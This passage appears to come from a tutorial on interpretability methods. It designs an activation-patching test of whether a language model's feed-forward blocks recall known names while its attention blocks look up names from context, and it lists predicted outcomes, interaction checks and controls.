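Completing a two-word name is a good example. After "She flew to Los", the model can supply "Angeles" from memory. After "The band Copper Lantern played first, and everyone liked Copper", it has to find "Lantern" earlier in the sentence. The claim could be that feed-forward blocks recall known names and attention blocks look up new ones.

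To test it, we pair each prompt with another that differs in one word. "Los" becomes "Hong", so the answer should be "Kong", and "Lantern" becomes "Window". We then run the original prompt, replace the outputs of all blocks of one kind at every position with their values from the paired prompt, and let the other blocks recompute. The claim predicts these answers:

| Outputs replaced | "She flew to Los" | "... everyone liked Copper" |
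|---|---|---|
| All attention blocks | Still "Angeles" | "Window" |
| All feed-forward blocks | "Kong" | Still "Lantern" |

We predict a particular answer for each swap, so the test checks what role a component plays, not just whether it matters. We might require the predicted answer in at least 90% of several hundred pairs for each of the four cases. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but we have to fix it before looking at the results.

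Any of the four cases can refute the claim. If replacing the feed-forward outputs changes "Lantern" to "Window", those blocks take part in the lookup. If it leaves "Angeles" unchanged, the memory must be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the attention blocks or the embedding of "Los".

The model could give all four predicted answers and still have blocks that depend heavily on each other. So we also measure how much the feed-forward swap lowers the logit of "Angeles" relative to "Kong", once with the normal attention outputs and once with the swapped ones. Effects of 4.0 and 3.8 would support the claim. Effects of 4.0 and 1.5 would count against it, because the feed-forward contribution would then depend on attention. A band called "Los Lantern" is a harder test, since memory and context suggest different words. If the jobs are separate, the feed-forward swap should have about the same effect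 on "Angeles" and "Kong" as before.

The paired prompts about the band both repeat the word "Copper", so swapping between them can't reveal blocks that detect the repetition. We add a less similar prompt in which the band is called "Silver Window". Replacing the attention outputs with values from this prompt should make the model stop predicting "Lantern", and replacing the feed-forward outputs should not.

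Several controls are needed:

- Random groups. In each layer, we toss a coin to decide which of the two blocks goes into the first group. These groups match the real ones in layer and number of blocks. If they separate the jobs just as well, the type of block isn't what matters.
- Other ablations. Average outputs and zeros can't produce "Kong" or "Window", but they should damage and spare the same abilities.
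- An untrained copy of the model, which should not show the pattern.
- New names, new sentence templates and, if possible, a second training run.
- Two networks with known answers. In one, memory and lookup use separate blocks. In the other, the lookup depends on a feed-forward block. The procedure should pass the first and fail the second.

A real model would probably fail the strict version. Balogh found that a linear map was a very poor substitute for the first feed-forward block in Pythia-2.8B, so later attention heads may well depend on that block's output to recognise any word. We could then limit the claim to later layers, but we would have to test the narrower claim on names and sentences we had not used to arrive at it.
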